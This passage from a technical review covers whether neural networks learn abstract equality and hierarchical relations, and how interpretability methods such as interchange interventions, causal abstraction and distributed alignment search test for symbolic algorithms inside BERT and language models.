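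The second experiment used the ABA sequences from the infant studies. Because Marcus had objected to training on examples of the wrong pattern, Geiger and colleagues trained an LSTM only on correct sequences. Their 20 objects gave 20 × 19 = 380 such sequences, and they trained the network on each one many times.

An ordinary language model picks its next word from a fixed list and never learns to pick words that were missing from training. Geiger and his colleagues avoided this problem by having the LSTM produce a vector and taking the object with the nearest vector as its prediction. Given a new object x, the network had to continue with some other object, then x, then an end marker. It learned this only after tens of thousands of training presentations, and pretrained vectors did not help. It mastered the training sequences much sooner, so for a long time it had memorized them without learning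 the general pattern. Still, it met a stricter standard than most of the 1999 models, because it had to produce the repeated item.

The third and fourth experiments used a hierarchical task that the psychologist David Premack had discussed in 1983. The input was two pairs, and the answer was "yes" if both pairs were "same" or both were "different". Premack had suggested that such reasoning about relations between relations might depend on language. The amount of training networks needed varied greatly with their design.

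| Network | Examples of the hierarchical task needed |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer | nearly 100,000 |
| Two hidden layers | over 20,000 |
| Two hidden layers, pretrained input vectors | upwards of 10,000 |
| Basic equality network, used three times | under 2,000 |

For the hierarchical task, Geiger and colleagues first trained a network on basic equality. They then applied it to each of the two pairs, and finally to the two hidden vectors it had computed for them. Without any training on the hierarchical task, the combined network scored above chance. Similarly, chimpanzees in a 1997 study passed a hierarchical task only if they had first learned to judge simple sameness.

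Without further training, accuracy was high when the answer was "no" but low when it was "yes", which makes the overall result less impressive. This is probably because the network had learned to call two vectors the same only if they were almost identical, and two "different" pairs can produce dissimilar hidden vectors. The network was therefore not yet comparing the relations themselves. A modest amount of further training largely corrected this, though two "different" pairs remained the hardest case.

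### How far the results reach

The main figures show results only for the best of the many settings that Geiger and colleagues tried, averaged over 20 runs. One setting that works reliably is enough to refute the claim that standard networks cannot learn equality, though reporting only the best would be a serious flaw if the goal had been to show that networks learn it easily. The appendix shows how results changed with vector size and hidden-layer size.

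A more important limit of the fourth experiment is that Geiger and colleagues connected the three copies of the network by hand, so the network did not have to discover that the task has two levels. They acknowledged this and suggested that methods for learning how to combine modules might remove the need for hand-made connections. The two-layer network in the third experiment learned the task without this help, but it needed over ten times as many examples.

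The amount of data is also a problem for modeling human learning, because people in sequence experiments typically receive only dozens or hundreds of examples. Geiger and colleagues replied that a person or an animal enters an experiment already "pretrained" by evolution and experience. Their first and fourth experiments fit this reply, but the second does not, because pretraining made no difference there.

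Another way to reduce the training data a network needs is to build more structure into it. In *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023) reviewed networks that pass on only the relations between objects. One design compares every pair of object vectors and sends only the resulting table of similarities to the later layers. "Dog, cat, dog" and "plane, car, plane" give much the same table, and the later layers cannot memorize the objects because they never receive them. One such network learned relational patterns from as few as four examples. Webb and colleagues estimated that young children typically need fewer than 20 and standard networks need thousands.

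*A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks* (Campbell and Cohen, 2024) reports a similar advantage for a network built to compute the distance between two inputs. It learned to judge similarity faster than a standard network and generalized sooner to sizes and brightnesses outside its training range. But the hand-built solution to equality also computes distance, so the designers had supplied much of the answer. These networks show what kind of structure makes learning efficient, but the experiments with standard networks are better evidence that learning is possible without it.

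Tong and Pehlevan showed that a network's training setup also matters. They varied the "richness" of learning, meaning how much the activity of the hidden units changes during training, by dividing the network's output by a constant γ and adjusting the learning rate to match. When γ is very small, tiny weight changes are enough to fit the training data, so the hidden units stay close to their random starting state. When γ is 1, the hidden units change substantially to suit the task.

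According to Tong and Pehlevan's formula, a rich network should be about 97% accurate on new objects after training on pairs made from five objects, regardless of vector length. With "lazy" training, the number of objects needed may grow with the square of the vector length. These results are consistent with the 1,000 examples in the first experiment because each object can occur in many examples. Tong and Pehlevan speculate that pigeons may learn more like lazy networks and humans more like rich ones. This would help with the puzzle about animals, but nobody yet knows how to measure richness in a living brain.

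### Sameness in pictures and language models

Geiger and colleagues tested only exact identity, the subject of the original dispute. They left open how a network would judge two different images of the same thing. Tong and Pehlevan partly addressed this by adding noise to the vectors, so that two copies of an object were no longer identical, and rich networks still came close to the best possible accuracy. Rich networks also learned to recognize matching shapes in simple images, even when one was rotated. With photographs, where "same" meant belonging to the same category, the richest network did worst, perhaps because it memorized the training images.

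Image networks had done poorly on such tasks. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, trained convolutional networks, a standard design for images, on ten kinds of shapes at once. With ordinary training, accuracy mostly stayed at chance, even on new images of the same kinds. They then used the same data for meta-learning, which looks for starting weights from which a network can quickly learn one kind of shape from a few examples. A six-layer network trained this way reached about 95% accuracy on seven of the ten kinds when each was withheld from training. The network still trains on four to ten labeled examples before it is tested, so the test is easier than one with new objects and no examples. But the result shows that changing only the training method, with the same network and data, can turn failure into success.

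Large models that handle both images and text can often tell whether two photographs show the same object. Marsili, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Same or Not?*, tested them on pairs of similar-looking household items, such as two white vases of slightly different shape. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 92.2% of the time. The much smaller Qwen2.5-VL scored 70.4% before training on 561,000 such questions and 88.9% after. Its accuracy on pairs of animals and plants also rose, from 74.4% to 92.7%, although it had trained only on household objects. Errors on these tasks may come from missing a small visual detail, so they are weak evidence of whether a model has the concept "same".

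Matching AA to BB separates the two abilities better, because the correct choice shares a relation with the sample but no objects. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, gave this task to models of this type and examined their internal activity. They found two competing mechanisms, an early one that groups images by their objects and a later one that groups them by relation. Switching off parts of the later mechanism also lowered performance on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, more than switching off random parts did.

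Language models also carry information about the ABA and ABB patterns that is partly independent of the words. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), researchers copied the activity of certain attention heads from one prompt into another. In Llama 3.1-8B, this restored accuracy on ABA to 83% whether or not the two prompts shared words. In two other models, copying between prompts with different words had only about half to three quarters of the effect, which suggests that their version of the rule still depended partly on particular words.

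## Looking for the algorithm inside the network, 2020 onward

Good scores on MoNLI were only weak evidence of how BERT reached its answers, so in 2020 Geiger and colleagues wrote the rule for "not" as an algorithm and searched for the algorithm's parts inside the fine-tuned network.

### An algorithm with one variable

They called the algorithm INFER. Its one variable, lexrel, is "forward" if the premise's noun entails the hypothesis's noun (as "pugs" entails "dogs") and "reverse" if the hypothesis's noun entails the premise's (as "elms" entails "trees").

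1. Compare the two nouns and store the result in lexrel.
2. If the sentences contain "not", output the opposite of lexrel.
3. Otherwise, output lexrel.

An output of "forward" means that the premise entails the hypothesis, and "reverse" corresponds to MoNLI's label "neutral".

If BERT works like this, one of its internal vectors should hold lexrel, and later layers should use that vector to reach the answer. Geiger and colleagues looked at 36 locations, three in each of BERT's twelve layers: the premise's noun, the hypothesis's noun, and a marker at the start of the input whose final vector gives BERT's answer.

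Geiger and his coauthors began with probes, small classifiers trained to read information off a network's internal vectors. A probe can succeed by memorizing its training examples, so they also trained probes on random labels and looked for locations where the real labels were easy to learn but the random ones were not. By this standard, lexrel was readable at 34 of the 36 locations, all except the marker's first two layers.

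That result shows little about what BERT does with the information. In 2021 Geiger and colleagues illustrated the problem with a tiny network that adds three numbers x, y and z. One hidden unit computes x + y, another holds z, and a third computes x + y + z, but only the third affects the output. A probe can recover x + y perfectly from the first unit, even though the network would give the same answers without that unit.

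### Swapping vectors between sentences

To find out whether BERT used lexrel, Geiger and colleagues introduced the interchange intervention, which replaces an internal vector computed on one input with the vector computed at the same place on another. Suppose that example i contains "not" and has "trees" in the premise and "elms" in the hypothesis. Its lexrel is "reverse", "not" turns this around, and the correct answer is "entailment". Example j has "pugs" in the premise and "dogs" in the hypothesis, so its lexrel is "forward". The intervention has three steps:

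1. Run BERT on j and record the vector at some location L.
2. Run BERT on i, but put the recorded vector in place of the one at L.
3. Let the later layers finish and read off the answer.

If the vector at L holds lexrel, the later layers now combine "forward" from the pugs and dogs with "not" from the trees and elms, and the answer should change to "neutral". If it stays the same, BERT must keep the crucial information elsewhere. Between two examples with the same lexrel, the swap should change nothing. In general, BERT matches INFER on a set of examples if every pair i and j in the set satisfies

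INFER[lexrel(i) → lexrel(j)](i) = BERT[L(i) → L(j)](i)

where the square brackets show which value or vector has replaced which.

Testing every pair at all 36 locations would have taken almost 300 million swaps. Geiger and colleagues instead tested random samples of pairs at each location, chose the most promising one (layer 3, above the hypothesis's noun) and ran all of the roughly 7 million swaps there. The equation did not hold for every pair, so they looked for subsets of MoNLI in which it did. They treated each example as a point, linked two points if the equation held in both directions, and searched for cliques, which are subsets in which every point is linked to every other. Finding the largest clique is too slow for a graph of this size, so they used a simple procedure that repeatedly removes poorly connected points. It found separate cliques of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, together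 9% of the 2,678.

This is the sense of "partially embed" in the paper's title. On each of these subsets, BERT's layer-3 vector had the same effects that lexrel has in INFER. The match may extend beyond these subsets, since BERT could store the relation in different places for different examples and the search could have missed larger cliques. But the largest clique involved only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns in MoNLI. Geiger and colleagues saw this as a sign of a coherent region of meaning, though vectors that held information about particular words could also explain it.

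For comparison, they calculated how many cliques would arise if a coin toss decided whether to link each pair. Among n examples, the expected number of cliques of size k is

C(n, k) × 2^(−k(k−1)/2)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples. The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would make large cliques astronomically common. The conclusion is nevertheless right: for any size above 20, the expected number is below 10⁻⁸.

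But coin tosses are a weak standard, because the results of real swaps are not independent. Suppose the vector at L had no effect and BERT answered every example correctly. The equation would then hold for every pair with the same lexrel. Half of all pairs would satisfy it, as with the coin tosses, yet 1,339 examples would form a single clique. Geiger and colleagues excluded this case by accepting only cliques in which some swaps changed the answer. But examples about the same nouns probably have similar vectors and respond alike to swaps, which makes large cliques much easier to obtain than the formula suggests.

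### Causal abstraction as a formal method

In the 2020 paper, Geiger and his coauthors acknowledged that their method had no formal grounding yet. The following year, Geiger and colleagues grounded it in the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a complicated one. They explained it with a network that adds x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y at one location and then adds z, which it keeps at another.

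Given (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. If the researcher replaces the vector at the first location with the one from (4, 5, 6), S should become 4 + 5 = 9 and the output should become 9 + 3 = 12. If the network gives the predicted output for every pair of inputs, and the same is true of the location for z, the two-step algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This test is more informative than a score for how much each unit contributes to the output. When a network adds 3 + 4 in one unit and 5 + 2 in another, a standard scoring method gives both units a 7, although they hold sums of different numbers.

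They applied the method to the two networks they had trained on MQNLI, BERT and the much less accurate BiLSTM. The algorithm was the natural-logic tree that had produced the dataset's labels, and they tested it one node at a time. For each node, they simplified the algorithm so that its only intermediate step was computing the relation at that node, such as the relation between the two object noun phrases. They took 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly, which gave a million ordered pairs, and swapped vectors at many candidate locations.

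For almost every node, the algorithm matched BERT on a significant share of the examples, while it matched the BiLSTM on much smaller subsets. Probes found the relation between the object noun phrases almost everywhere, but swaps showed that only a few locations used it, the best being in layer 4 above the premise's adjective.

The BiLSTM is a better comparison than coin tosses because it shows that the method can give a negative result for a real trained network. But each node had its own simplified algorithm and its own subset of examples, so the results do not show that BERT works through the whole tree on any one sentence pair.

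### Variables spread over many neurons

These studies assumed that each variable has its own group of neurons, and they had to try out candidate groups one by one. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, removed both limitations. Their small example is a network that computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden units:

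h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

It outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, which happens only when p and q are both 1 (0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88).

The weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so both hidden units mix p and q. When p = 0 and q = 1, replacing h₁ with its value from the run in which both inputs are 1 would change the answer to "true" if h₁ stood for p. Instead, the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still answers "false". Rotating the hidden values back gives two coordinates that are exactly p and q. Replacing the first coordinate with its value from the run in which both inputs are 1, then restoring the rotation, gives hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28, and the network answers "true".

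Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find such a rotation. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the rotation until swaps in the new coordinates have the effects that the algorithm predicts. The score is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

Geiger and colleagues used their two early tasks as test cases. For hierarchical equality, the algorithm's variables were whether the two objects in the first pair were the same and whether the two in the second pair were. For MoNLI, they were lexrel and whether "not" was present. The table gives the best scores. With two possible answers, a score near 50% is no better than chance.

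| What the aligned parts of the network hold | Hierarchical equality | MoNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Both of the algorithm's variables | 100% | 100% |
| The same, using the closest groups of unrotated neurons | 73% | 51% |
| Only the identity of the first object or word | 55% | 96% |
| A relation, split into the identities of the things related | 51% | 98% |

The scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of three runs and were measured on the same swaps used to find the rotation. The paper also reports a brute-force search over unrotated neurons, but all nine of the search's scores for MoNLI are identical to those for equality. This looks like a copying error, so this report omits them.

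In the equality network, Geiger and colleagues could not split the part that encoded "the first pair is the same" into separate parts for the two objects, so they concluded that the network had learned an abstract relation. In BERT, the part that appeared to encode lexrel, the entailment relation between two words, split almost perfectly into the identities of those words. The researchers called it a "data structure" containing two words rather than a representation of entailment.

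This weakens the 2020 result. A vector that carries both "pugs" and "dogs" also carries everything needed to compute their relation, so it can pass the swap test even if BERT hasn't yet computed it. The same may not be true of the 2020 experiment, which used a differently trained BERT and a different location. But an explanation in terms of particular words would fit its clique, which had only 13 specific nouns.

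Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on untrained networks, which solved hierarchical equality only at chance. The score stayed at chance for small networks and rose only when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 input units, so a search with enough freedom can find a match that training did not create. This is less of a concern for the equality networks in the table, which had 16 or 32 neurons per layer.

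### What a match proves

For hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues concluded that the difference between the network and the symbolic algorithm was "one of implementation". Fodor and Pylyshyn would presumably have said the same, but here the network had learned to implement the algorithm through ordinary training, without anyone building it in.

The result is also relevant to Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that parts recovered from Smolensky's vectors by calculation cannot cause anything. Finding a variable by rotation also takes calculation, yet changing that variable changes the network's answer as predicted. Someone could still insist that a symbol must be a separate physical item, but that disagreement would be more about the word "symbol" than about how the network behaves.

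Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raised a more damaging objection to the search itself in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They proved that if any reversible map may replace a rotation, almost any algorithm that solves a task matches almost any network that solves it. Their theorem assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can still lead to every answer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Roughly, if every input produces a distinct vector in a layer, a complicated enough map can perform the computation credited to the network by identifying the input, computing what the algorithm would answer after a swap, and choosing a vector that makes the network give that answer.

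Their experiments show that this also happens in practice. When they repeated the hierarchical equality experiment using rotations, the match was good in the first layer and poor in the third, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With flexible non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. These maps reached over 80% even on networks with random weights, which cannot do the task.

They also tested language models on sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, which the model should complete with "Juana". Non-linear maps scored 100% even on models with random weights. Rotations came close to a perfect match only on a fully trained model, so the simplicity of the map does carry information about what a network has learned. Other experiments suggested that the equality network's hidden vectors still contain the identity of the first object,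 in a form that rotations do not detect. The finding that the network's relations do not split into objects therefore holds only if the maps are limited to rotations.

Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Icard replied in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept that any such match counts as implementing the algorithm, because it shows a researcher how to control the network, but they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. One of their examples is a circuit for hierarchical equality that computes whether the first pair is the same and separately computes the final answer in a single step. No part of the circuit represents whether the second pair is the same, but this can be deduced from the other two values, so a suitable map makes the circuit match the usual algorithm. Many people would still say that the circuit solves the task differently.

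In their view, a good explanation also predicts what happens with new kinds of input. A child who compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by the usual algorithm, and who can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, should be able to compare pairs of arrows without further training. A contrived map fitted to shapes and faces doesn't support that prediction. They cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps alone helped predict a language model's behavior on altered versions of a task.

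This answer is reasonable, but it requires more than the usual test on unseen examples. Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on held-out swaps, and the maps still succeeded on untrained networks. The new inputs therefore have to differ in kind from those used to find the map.

A simpler safeguard is to allow only linear maps. This is somewhat justified because later layers can easily use information in that form, but it can miss real structure. Csordás, Geiger and others found that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's size, which no linear map can separate. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

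### Symbol-like structure in language models

The wider dispute has also moved from behavior to mechanisms. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that modern networks now combine familiar parts in new ways, produce novel sentences and learn from few examples. These abilities used to be the main evidence that human thought relies on symbols. Griffiths and colleagues think that, because networks share them, these abilities no longer support a symbolic account of how the mind works, although symbols may still best describe the problems it solves. Defenders of the symbolic account would need new kinds of evidence, or would need to show that networks succeed by implementing symbolic systems.

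The evidence on that last point is mixed. Researchers have found groups of components inside language models that carry out recognizable steps, including attention heads that copy items largely regardless of what they are. But Griffiths and colleagues note that these mechanisms are often brittle. For example, the mechanism researchers identified for sentences like the Juana and Kristi example breaks down after small changes in syntax.

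The most direct evidence for symbolic structure comes from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. One of them is Smolensky, and they tested whether ordinary networks learn the tensor products that Smolensky had once proposed as a design. If f is the vector for a word and r the vector for its position, such as subject or object, the equation for a whole sentence is

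W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where W and b reshape the result to fit the network. McCoy and colleagues adjusted the numbers in this equation until its output was as close as possible to the network's own vectors. They then fed that output to the rest of the network in place of the originals.

The networks' behavior hardly changed, both in small networks trained to manipulate lists, such as by reversing a string of letters, and in seven language models, including Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 3 27B. McCoy and colleagues could also edit a network's internal representation of a sentence. In the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the subject's adjective position to the object's, and the network then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

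Sutter and colleagues' objection applies less to this method, because the equation has to build every vector from the same set of words and positions, which leaves little room for a hidden lookup table. In another test, McCoy and colleagues fitted the equation to sentences in which "scientist" appeared but was never the subject. The equation still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject, so the network must have been combining words with positions in a regular way.

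This is close to the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded. The training data may partly explain it. Griffiths and colleagues point out that the networks with these abilities learned from language, computer code and mathematics, which are themselves symbolic systems.
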